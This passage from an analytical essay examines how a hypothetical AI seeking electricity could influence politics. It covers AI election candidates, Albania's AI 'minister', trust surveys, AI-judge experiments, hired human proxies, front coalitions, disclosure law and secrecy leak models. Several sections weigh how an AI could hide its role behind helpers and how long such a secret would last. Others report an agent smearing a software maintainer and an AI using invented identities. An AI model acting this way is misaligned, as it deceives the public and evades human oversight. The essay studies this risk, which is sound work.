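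These people have very different amounts of power over the AI. Delaware's committee could have an AIC dissolved, while the founder of a memberless LLC could do nothing after resigning. The lawyer's power is in between, since she can turn down a case but can't stop another lawyer from taking it. The LLC would therefore give an AI the most freedom, but it is also the arrangement most likely to fail if the city's lawyers asked the court to examine who controlled the plaintiff.

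The simplest plan for the AI in the data centre would still be to let the owner sue. The AI would need its own company mainly if the owner had decided to accept the cap. Even then, it would have to show that the ordinance was unlawful, because a judge can't strike it down merely for being a bad idea.

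## Whether the public would accept an AI in a position of authority

An AI that ran a city could repeal an ordinance without going to court, because a city council, unlike a judge, can repeal one simply because it dislikes it. The law reserves such offices for people, but a few politicians and campaigners have proposed AI systems for them anyway, with a human formally holding the post. Researchers have also surveyed thousands of people about how much they trust AI and whether they think an AI judge is fair.

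### Two candidates in 2024

Victor Miller, a librarian, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to let a chatbot govern. He built the chatbot himself, modelled it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and named it VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that Miller offered to serve as VIC's "meat avatar" and carry out its duties. He won 327 of the 11,036 votes in the primary on 20 August 2024, or about 3%. According to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*, he finished fourth of six candidates, and only the top two advanced.

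Officials never accepted that an AI was running. Only qualified voters can be candidates, they explained in Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024), so the candidate was Miller. Wyoming may print the name a candidate is generally known by, but Miller wasn't generally known as VIC, the chatbot's name. OpenAI also tried to shut the chatbot down, so a mayor who depended on it would have needed the company's permission to keep governing.

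Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood as "AI Steve" in Brighton Pavilion at the general election of 4 July 2024. NDTV reported that his AI avatar could hold up to 10,000 conversations with voters at once and suggest policies. In his statement on the *AI Steve* page of the election website Who Can I Vote For?, Endacott promised to attend Parliament "physically" and let constituents' feedback to the avatar guide his votes. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, which lists him under the surname AI, shows that he won 179 of 52,363 valid votes (0.3%) and finished last of eight candidates.

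It is hard to tell how much AI affected these results. Independents with odd platforms usually do badly, and nobody knows how many votes either man would have won without a chatbot. Both got far more press coverage than a fringe candidate usually gets, which makes the results slightly better evidence of what voters thought of the AI. But the chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so voters who simply wanted a competent mayor had a good reason to reject VIC that might not apply to a newer system.

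Neither man suggested that his AI had goals of its own. If voters did reject these candidates because of the AI, they would have even more reason to reject an AI with such goals. A win for VIC would have been harder to interpret, because people who would elect a helpful tool might not elect an AI that acts on its own behalf.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella ("sun") as a member of his new cabinet, without asking the voters. Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which private companies bid for government contracts, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). Rama said it would help make tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*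 (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state body, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", on top of his duties as prime minister. Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or the law, and ignored the rules for appointing ministers.

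The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), it held that it could not review the decrees in the abstract because they were addressed to the prime minister alone and laid down no general rules. It also held that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The decrees stay in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes, but the court never decided whether presenting an AI as a minister is constitutional.

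The court found that Diella was a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that it had not become a member of the cabinet. The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that whoever holds the power by law remains responsible for what they do with the tool. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the main question, because a minister has to be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility. They also thought that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

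The majority's reasoning works well for a tool, but it would leave a gap if an AI had a stake in its own decisions. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court explains that the rules on eligibility and incompatible roles don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person. Such rules help keep ministers from deciding matters in which they have a stake. Suppose an AI ranked the bids for a contract and stood to gain electricity if a certain bidder won. No such rule would cover the AI, and the official who signed the contract would have to answer for a bias he might never have noticed.

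Diella has done much less than Rama first promised. After the publicity faded, DW found it still giving simple answers to users of the government website. In August 2026, the plan was for it to eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then, prosecutors had accused senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusations are against the officials, not the software. But a company that loses a tender because of an AI's judgement has to trust the people who can change the AI, and here those people worked for AKSHI.

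Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, which will join Diella in handling procurement. His remarks in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* are more cautious than those of 2025. He expects losing bidders to want to check every page at first, and he promises that they will be able to audit the process by hand. He hopes people will eventually believe that there are "rightful winners and deserving losers". Allowing audits is a sensible way to seek acceptance, because bidders can check the AI's decisions rather than having to trust them.

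Albanians never voted on Diella's appointment, so it is poor evidence of what the public would accept. It does show that a prime minister can easily give an AI a title if he keeps the powers himself.

### What people mean by trusting AI

The best-known survey result looks much better for AI. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The index covers seven rounds of international surveys, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public opinion on AI.

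*Who do you trust more* (2025), a Project Liberty newsletter, reports that 58% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the same 30-point gap. Respondents probably answered separate questions about chatbots and officials, so the figures don't show that most people compared the two and preferred the chatbot. If the questions were separate, the share who trusted their chatbot but not their officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted a chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both.

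The survey also asked people whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, which is closer to asking whether they would let it govern. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 38% of about 1,058 participants in one round thought so. That is a large share, but well short of the majority that the headline suggests. According to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025. Each round had roughly 1,000 participants, or about 15 per country on average, so the results can't show what voters in any one country think.

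Project Liberty calls the comparison between chatbots and officials "apples-to-oranges". People choose their chatbot and can stop using it whenever they like, but even a representative they voted against can raise their taxes. People might trust a chatbot less if it had that kind of power over them.

People also trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. In the Global Dialogues, 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Part of this gap may come from the wording, since the survey asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests and whether companies would "do what is right". Still, the gap is large, and it's a little worrying because a company can change its chatbot overnight.

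By contrast, *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), a survey by the polling firm Morning Consult, found that AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories, after adjusting for how well people knew them. Of the AI brands surveyed, 60% were in the most distrusted quarter of more than 3,000 brands. Trust was falling even as more people used AI. But these are judgements of an industry and its products, so they are fairly consistent with the low trust in AI companies that the Global Dialogues found. Someone could distrust the industry and still trust the chatbot they talk to regularly.

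Trusting a chatbot's answers is different from accepting its authority, since people can check a fact with a chatbot without committing themselves to obeying it. Swenson and Sanders (2024) reported in *Most Americans don’t trust AI, chatbots or search results* that a majority of Americans did not trust these sources to give them accurate election information. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, and people who now accept their answers may have good reason to.

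A 2018 Pew Research Center question comes closer to measuring whether people would obey an AI. Pew asked Americans about using automated scores to assess the risk posed by people up for parole. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, 42% found this acceptable and 56% did not. However, the score was only an aid to a parole decision.

| Question | Kind of trust | Result | Source |
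|---|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots and search results give accurate election information? | In an answer | Most Americans did not trust them to (2024) | Swenson and Sanders |
| Will your chatbot act in your best interests? | In the chatbot's motives | 58% trusted it to (2025) | Project Liberty |
| Will AI companies do what is right? | In the maker | About 34% trusted them to (2025) | Collective Intelligence Project |
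| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your government representatives? | In AI as a decision-maker | 38% thought so (2025) | Collective Intelligence Project |
| Are automated risk scores acceptable in parole cases? | In AI's use by an authority | 42% said yes (2018) | *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* |

The second and fourth questions imply that the AI is on the respondent's side. Someone who believes that an AI would make better decisions "on their behalf" is picturing an AI that acts for them. The 38% did not say they would accept an AI that wanted the cap gone for its own purposes. The figure is therefore better evidence that an AI could win support while people thought it was working for them than that it could keep that support once they no longer thought so.

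### Experiments with AI judges

Experiments can show what would change people's minds more easily than surveys can, because researchers vary one feature of a decision at a time. An early example is *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia. In two experiments, people read about a legal case with either a human or an AI judge and rated the fairness of the procedure. The researchers also varied whether the judge held a hearing and whether people could understand the basis for the decision.

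People rated the AI's procedure as less fair than a human judge's, a difference that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call the "human-AI fairness gap". Giving the parties a hearing and making the decision easier to interpret narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances people thought the AI no less fair than a human judge. They mainly doubted whether the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. They worried less about whether the parties would have a chance to speak or be understood by the AI.

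This finding is encouraging for anyone who thinks an AI could earn recognition by doing good work. Better performance wouldn't help if people mainly objected to a machine's lack of humanity, but a court could respond to doubts about accuracy by testing the AI and publishing the results. However, the participants were judging a procedure on paper and had nothing to lose. Someone whom an AI had just sentenced to prison might be less satisfied with the hearing it gave them.

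Later work suggests that the gap has not gone away. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that compared AI with human judges and found a general aversion to AI. People saw it as riskier, less permissible and less socially acceptable. Social approval was slightly higher in cases that centred on fairness, and members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority population did. One possible explanation is that people who expect human judges to be biased against them have less to lose from an AI judge.

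People also see decisions as fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest them, according to research summarised in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021). In an experiment by Lee and colleagues on dividing things within a group, participants thought the outcome fairer when they could correct or appeal it. People also think it less fair if the original decision-maker hears the appeal. This might be a problem for an AI court, since the appeal could go to another copy of the model that decided the case. Having a human judge hear the appeal would solve the problem, but the AI would then not have final authority.

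People's opinion of a decision-maker also depends on whether it decides in their favor. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told online workers that an algorithm had examined their work history and either passed or failed them for a special qualification. They also told some workers that the algorithm made many more mistakes with certain groups, for example an error rate of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it passed them, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was biased.

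That is a problem for every authority, human or artificial, because it needs the losers' acceptance most. If an AI mayor scrapped the cap, the data centre's owner would probably think the procedure had been very fair. The residents would look for flaws in it, and they would quickly find one if the AI stood to gain from the decision.

None of the AI systems in these experiments had a stake in the outcome. The results probably carry over to an AI that has a stake and hides it, since people would see the same hearing and read the same reasons. Such an AI might even gain more from the hearing and the reasons than an honest one would. MacCoun warns that people who feel well treated are easier to manipulate, and an AI could hold a patient, courteous hearing on the ordinance after it had already decided what to do.

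The results are a much poorer guide to how people react when they know about the judge's stake in the case. If Tyler is right that deference depends partly on trust in an authority's motives, a hearing may do little to increase deference once everyone knows about that stake. Researchers could easily test this by telling some participants that the AI judge gets its electricity from one of the parties. I expect the fairness gap to widen sharply.

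### An AI with something to gain

Much of the appeal of an AI official comes from a low opinion of human officials. Rama offered Diella as a cure for corruption, and Endacott launched AI Steve because he was frustrated with "standard politics". An AI looks attractive by comparison because it doesn't take bribes, have relatives to favor or need a job after leaving office. But an AI that wants electricity for itself loses this advantage, at least among people who know what it wants.

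That would probably disqualify it as a judge, but politicians don't have to be neutral. Farmers elect farmers because they want someone who shares their interests, and this is widely accepted. If the law let an AI stand for office and it campaigned openly against the cap, it would be doing what many human candidates do. It would still need voters who wanted the same thing, such as people who worked at the data centre or hoped it would expand.

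Some voters might also sympathise with the AI. In the Global Dialogues, 36.3% of people said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. People who think an AI can suffer may decide that its need for electricity deserves some weight, which is close to what Grace fears. But people can have that feeling during a conversation without wanting the AI as mayor, just as they can care about an animal's welfare without wanting it to hold office.

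Even sympathetic voters who wanted to scrap the cap could instead elect a human who had promised to do so, and whom they could question, sue or vote out. An AI candidate would have to be much more competent for them to prefer it, and they would have to take its competence on trust. The AI in the data centre would find it simpler to help the human candidate win.

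## How far human helpers, front organisations and allied firms can be relied on

An AI that relies on people or companies to act for it faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The AI is the principal, and the person or company is the agent, which has its own aims and whose work the AI cannot fully observe. A candidate who won a council seat with an AI's help could still vote to keep the cap on data centres. A hired consultant could take the fee and do nothing, and the company that owns the data centre could decide that a lawsuit costs too much.

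Suppose the AI pays a consultant to win over two council members at a private lunch. The AI has only his word for what they said. If the council drops the cap, he will take the credit, even if both members had already made up their minds. If it keeps the cap, he can blame the residents. The AI could pay him only for success, but that would give him a reason to make the members promises that would look very bad if a newspaper reported them.

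### Enforcing a bargain without a court

People who need to rely on others write contracts, and sue if they have to. An AI acting for itself can't sue in its own name, so it would need bargains that work without a court.

One way an AI could pay human helpers is through escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases it when the buyer approves the work. This suits tasks that are easy to check, such as photographing a shop front, but not persuading a council member, because a change of mind is hard to verify. The AI could also pay in small instalments and stop if a helper slacked off, or build up a record as a reliable payer. But if it kept changing names to avoid attention, it would have to rebuild that record each time.

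Supervision is the part of the problem an AI would handle best, since it could easily check every receipt and read every message from thousands of helpers. But supervision also creates evidence, because a helper who has to send photographs, receipts and a daily report can give copies to a journalist if he changes his mind about helping.

### How long a secret would last

Suppose each helper who knows about the AI independently has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme. With *n* such helpers, the chance that the scheme stays hidden is 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 helpers, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500.

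Helpers who don't know about the AI weaken this result, because they have no secret to give away. If 500 people take part in a campaign and only 10 of them know who is behind it, the chance of secrecy is close to 90% again. It is probably somewhat lower in practice, because a helper who has never met the client or heard their voice may start to wonder about them and mention it to someone.

It also matters whether the helpers' decisions to talk are independent. Suppose there is an even chance of a big scandal about AI in politics, and each helper has a 2% chance of talking if it happens and no chance if it doesn't. Each helper's overall chance is still 1%, but a scheme with 500 helpers stays hidden about half the time, because they all keep quiet when there is no scandal. Other shared risks make things worse for the AI. If it pays everyone from one account, a single leaked bank statement could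 expose the scheme, and a small group is hardly safer from that than a large one.

The 1% is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate the real figure from secrets that had come out. His model gives each conspirator a small probability *p* of revealing the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. With *N* conspirators, the probability that at least one does so is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats φ as a yearly rate of exposure, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−tφ).

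He used three cases: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and he deliberately overestimated how many people knew. This gave values of *p* from about 4 in a million a year, for PRISM, to about 2.5 in 10,000, for the FBI. Both are far below 1%, and they make a great difference to the chance of staying hidden:

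| Informed helpers | 1% risk each, in total | Grimes's lowest rate, over ten years | Grimes's highest rate, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | More than 99.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.6% | 79% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 96% | 11% |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, although at his lowest estimated rate of exposure, a group of 1,000 has only a 4% chance of being exposed within ten years. A 4% chance might be enough to make someone doubt an old conspiracy theory, but an AI with a lot to gain could easily accept the risk.

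The formula also breaks down when the risk per person is high. Because φ is a probability, it can't be more than 1, so the formula gives a group of any size at least a 37% chance of lasting a year. For 500 helpers with a yearly risk of 1% each, it gives about 37%, but multiplying together their individual 99% chances gives less than 1%. The error is small at the rates Grimes estimated, at least for groups of a few hundred.

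*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a different mistake about five weeks after the original paper. The equations for groups that shrink over time had made the total chance of exposure rise and then fall, which would mean that an exposed secret could become hidden again. In the corrected version, the total never falls. The main conclusions still held because they concerned groups of constant size. If an AI dismissed its helpers after the council's vote, its total risk of exposure would therefore grow more slowly but would not shrink.

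Dismissing hired helpers might even backfire, because they could be most likely to talk just after the payments stop. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper in which Grimes applied the corrected model, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that a person's chance of talking doesn't depend on how long they have kept quiet. That assumption is doubtful for helpers whose reason to keep quiet may end with their pay.

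The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the most detailed criticism of Grimes in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that we can't infer from three exposed secrets how many others have stayed hidden, so Grimes may have overstated how often people leak. Hagen also objects to using the size of an institution as a measure of how many people knew. This second objection makes an AI's human helpers look less reliable. If only 300 of the 30,000 people Grimes counted for PRISM really knew about it, his method gives a leak rate 100 times higher for people who know the secret, as informed helpers would.

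Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who notes that the people who exposed the three secrets were outsiders to the conspiracies who worked in or near the institution and found out. An AI would therefore risk exposure by its helpers' colleagues, bookkeepers and spouses as well as by the helpers themselves.

However, a leak doesn't always end a secret, although Grimes assumed it would. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the National Security Agency, and Hagen says little came of it. Edward Snowden had far more effect in 2013 because he brought documents. A consultant who told the council that his client was an AI would also need proof, or he might just sound eccentric. If the AI only wanted to get past one vote, it might not need lasting secrecy anyway.

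These objections leave the true leak rate very uncertain, but whatever it is, a scheme is safer when fewer people know about it.

### What paid helpers have delivered

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. It is well suited to an AI looking for human proxies because software can post a task without anyone opening a browser, and the site holds the payment in escrow. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no figure for completed tasks.

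Independent counts suggest that very few people have been hired through the site. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 public listings on 20 February, which had room for 12,049 workers in total. The listings had received tens of thousands of applications, but requesters had filled almost none of the places. Requesters can close a listing without hiring anyone, and 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no places filled. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked, sent in a screenshot and never heard back.

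The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers had a similar experience, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered his services at $5 an hour, but no AI contacted him, so he applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He made nothing in two days. Wilkins complains in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* that the known cases look like advertising, as the flower delivery does.

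It is also hard to tell how many of the requesters were AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. The site labelled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 cases, so workers had no reliable way of knowing whether they were dealing with an AI. When YeckehZaare looked at the market again on 31 May for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), it had 779 listings that asked someone to do a task, more than half of them already cancelled. Only 72 labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and those came from 20 display names. Users or the platforms supply these labels, which don't prove that an AI acted independently.

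YeckehZaare focused mainly on the proof that requesters demand from workers. About 37% of the listings asked for a photograph, 31% for proof of identity and 27% for a video. These demands respond to the principal-agent problem, since a requester who can't be there has to check the work somehow. They would also make it harder for an AI to stay hidden. A resident paid to speak against the ordinance might have to film himself doing it and upload the video to a company's servers, and a court could later order the company to hand it over.

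An AI that deals with many people through one platform also leaves patterns. Using only public data, Mehta and Deshkumar traced 20 listings, posted under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", to a single account. The median gap between posts was 28 seconds. An AI could slow down and open more accounts, but it would have to anticipate every such pattern.

In most of these cases the AI, if there was one, was a tool or a delegate. The flower delivery served a start-up that wanted publicity. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted software tasks, apparently from inside a program for writing code, which looks like a delegate passing on part of its work. An agent called "Bubo Dangerson" came closest to being a principal. It offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote "I need a body". The post received 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think it was consistent with autonomous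 writing, but a person could have told the agent to seek a body, or written the line as a joke.

RentAHuman suggests that an AI would have no trouble finding people willing to work for pay. However, creating a profile is free, and nobody has tested whether these people would keep a secret or attend a second council meeting. The low number of completed jobs may also reflect a new market with careless requesters more than the workers themselves. A patient AI that paid on time would probably do better than these requesters.

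### Supporters nobody hired

The people who wanted GPT-4o back are better evidence of loyalty, since they campaigned for the model without pay. They succeeded at first, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days of removing it in August 2025. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed protests, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

This is a rare case in which a firm's interest conflicted with an AI's supposed interest. A model that wanted to keep running would have wanted the campaign to succeed, while OpenAI wanted to stop supporting an old product. OpenAI prevailed because it controlled the computers. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o had such a goal or organised anyone. It was a tool that its users had grown fond of. Their devotion lasted at least six months, but there were too few of them to make OpenAI change its mind a second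 time.

In February 2026, an AI agent tried to turn readers against Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. He had rejected a code change from the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted human contributors. The agent looked into his background and published an article accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his own position. It didn't get its code accepted, but Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its article and not his.

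An anonymous person later claimed to have set up the agent and given it little supervision. If that is right, the agent was acting for a person who wanted to contribute to open-source software, and it chose a nasty way to do so. No company stood to gain from its success. The people who sided with the agent risked nothing by writing a comment, so the episode shows that an AI can attract sympathy quickly but gives little evidence of how far it could rely on that sympathy. It is still a little unsettling that an agent so openly a machine found any supporters. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for the British government, reported that an AI had used invented identities to seek a software maintainer's cooperation, but the maintainer refused.

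An AI might also try to look popular with other AIs. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had more than 1.6 million registered agents within about a week of opening. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database, or nearly 100 agents for each owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz said that he had told his own agent to register a million users. He also found that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

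Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds that several widely shared posts were fake. Some of the posts about agents wanting to talk in private appear to have been advertisements for commercial services. So Moltbook had people posing as AIs, people steering AIs and probably some AIs writing largely on their own. The agents were mostly tools or delegates of their owners, and nobody could have told an agent's interests from its owner's by reading the posts. A council that received a petition from a million AI agents would have good reason to ask how many people had sent it. Wiz found out almost at once how many people were behind Moltbook's agents, because the site's database was badly secured. The simple leak calculation leaves out this kind of shared risk.

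### Coalitions and political committees

Organisations tend to outlast individual helpers and can keep going after a member leaves. Press reports in 2026 revealed that OpenAI was funding a coalition that campaigned for children's safety in California. The company's interest in the subject was already public, because in January it and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had announced their support for a ballot measure on children and AI. But leaders of some groups that the coalition had approached complained that they had not known about OpenAI's role in it.

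This comes close to a front organisation, at least for members who didn't know who was paying. They were unwitting human proxies, useful because people trust children's charities more than AI companies. But the charities could leave once they learned about the money, and the company would then lose the benefit of that trust. A company that wants such groups to stay would do better to tell them about the funding at the start, even if some then decline to join.

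The client here was OpenAI, and there is no sign that an AI was involved, except perhaps in the drafting. The company wanted rules it could accept. A model with its own goal might have wanted the same rules, or none at all. Since no such model took part, we can't learn from this case whether a company would notice if its AI's aims began to replace its own.

The AI industry has been more open about its money in elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can accept unlimited donations, including from companies, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Platformer reports that it had $125 million in early 2026, with contributions from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta put $65 million into two other super PACs to help elect state candidates friendly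 to AI.

AI companies disagree about regulation, however, though presumably they all want enough electricity for their data centres. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI. An AI that relied on "the industry" to defend its interests would find different firms paying for opposing campaigns.

Winning elections is also a poor measure of what such committees achieve. They can improve their record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and they can influence politicians who fear becoming the next target. The cryptocurrency industry did both in 2024 through the super PAC Fairshake, which spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. The advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. Porter lost and other politicians took notice, although it is unclear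 how much Fairshake contributed, because she faced a better-funded opponent.

An AI could benefit from this kind of spending without doing anything. If a super PAC helped elect a council or legislature that opposed limits on data centres, the AI in the city would get its electricity, even if the committee had at most used it to write advertisements. As with the data centre's owner, nobody could tell the donors' interest from the AI's until the two conflicted, and then the donors could stop giving.

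### What the law makes public about the client

Some of this activity has to be public. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people who lobby Congress or federal officials for pay to register once their work passes certain thresholds, and to name the client who employs or retains them. If a coalition hires the lobbyist, the client is the coalition, not its individual members. The registration must also name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it.

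That last rule exposes some hidden backers, but it covers only organisations, so an AI that directed the lobbying through someone else's company would not appear. The act also leaves out campaigns that persuade members of the public to contact their representatives, which is where astroturfing usually happens. And because the act is federal, lobbying over the ordinance would come under city or state rules, which vary widely.

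A super PAC has to report the name of everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and it is illegal to give money in another person's name. But if the donor is a nonprofit organisation that doesn't have to name its own donors, the public record shows only the nonprofit. California goes further for ballot measures and requires many advertisements to list the committee's top three donors of $50,000 or more. A rule like that wouldn't have helped the children's groups when the first email arrived, because a private invitation to join a coalition is not an advertisement.

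The ban on giving in another person's name is hard to apply to an AI because it assumes two persons, one who supplies the money and one who lends a name. If an AI earned money through its human helper's account, the law would probably treat the money as the helper's and the helper as the true donor. A prosecutor could argue otherwise, but would have to explain whose money it was, since an AI cannot own any.

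The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 offers a stricter model. A person who does political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or individual generally has to register, even if the foreign party only made a request and there was no contract or payment. Congress could write a similar law for people who lobby at the request of an AI, and it would cover unpaid supporters as well as hired ones. It would do nothing about helpers who don't know that their client is an AI, because they wouldn't know to register.

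All these laws are designed to reveal who pays for a campaign, and they don't require anyone to disclose who thought of it. If the data centre's owner hired a lobbyist on its AI's advice and filed every form correctly, the public record would name the company as the client but wouldn't show that the campaign had started with an AI.

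## Whether people discount a message once they know an AI wrote it

If residents learned that an AI had started the campaign against the ordinance, they might reject everything it had told them, or they might decide that the arguments were good anyway. Their reaction probably also depends on when they find out. Disclosure means telling people before they read a message that an AI wrote or sent it. With exposure, they find out afterward, when they may already have changed their minds, and they also learn that somebody hid the author from them. Most experiments test only disclosure, because labeling a text is easy, whereas testing exposure requires deceiving people first.

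### Labels on policy arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labelling an argument as AI-generated makes it less convincing. In July 2024 the researchers recruited 1,725 Americans online and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each person rated their support for one of four policies, which included paying college athletes and importing drugs, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a message in favour of the policy and rated their support again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected only factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

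The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). It rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more). Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown the human label.

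A study of this size could have missed a modest effect. Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, and the confidence interval allows for a loss of up to 2.89 points, about 30% of the average effect. When they excluded people who didn't believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, which could matter in a council election because older people tend to vote more. The study is good evidence that people don't reject an argument outright when they learn an AI wrote it, but they may discount it somewhat.

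Comparing AI-labelled messages with unlabelled ones is an imperfect test of whether knowing that an AI wrote a message makes a difference, because 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written it anyway. Comparing the AI label with the human label is a better test, and the study's results for that comparison are more compatible with a discount. The unlabelled comparison is still the right one for judging a law that requires AI labels, since human writing would carry no label.

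The study's conditions also favoured the AI. Gallegos and colleagues picked policies on which few people have firm opinions and called the AI an "expert". They had the messages rely on evidence and expert endorsements, so a reader who trusted the named experts didn't have to trust whoever wrote the message.

A British experiment found that labeling a text as AI-generated can lower people's opinion of it without changing their opinion of the policy it discusses. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 people an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Their sample was better than most because they drew it at random from British addresses rather than from people who sign up for surveys. For half the readers, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had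 generated it.

Readers who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also 0.096 points less interested in learning about basic income on a four-point scale. Their support for the policy was 0.022 points lower on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.616). That p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.11 points lower to 0.06 points higher, so a large effect on support is unlikely here too.

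However, Wang and colleagues asked for people's views only after they had read an article, and every participant read one. The results therefore don't show how much the articles persuaded people. If the articles changed few minds, the label had little persuasion to reduce. This makes the result on support weaker evidence than the American one, despite the better sample.

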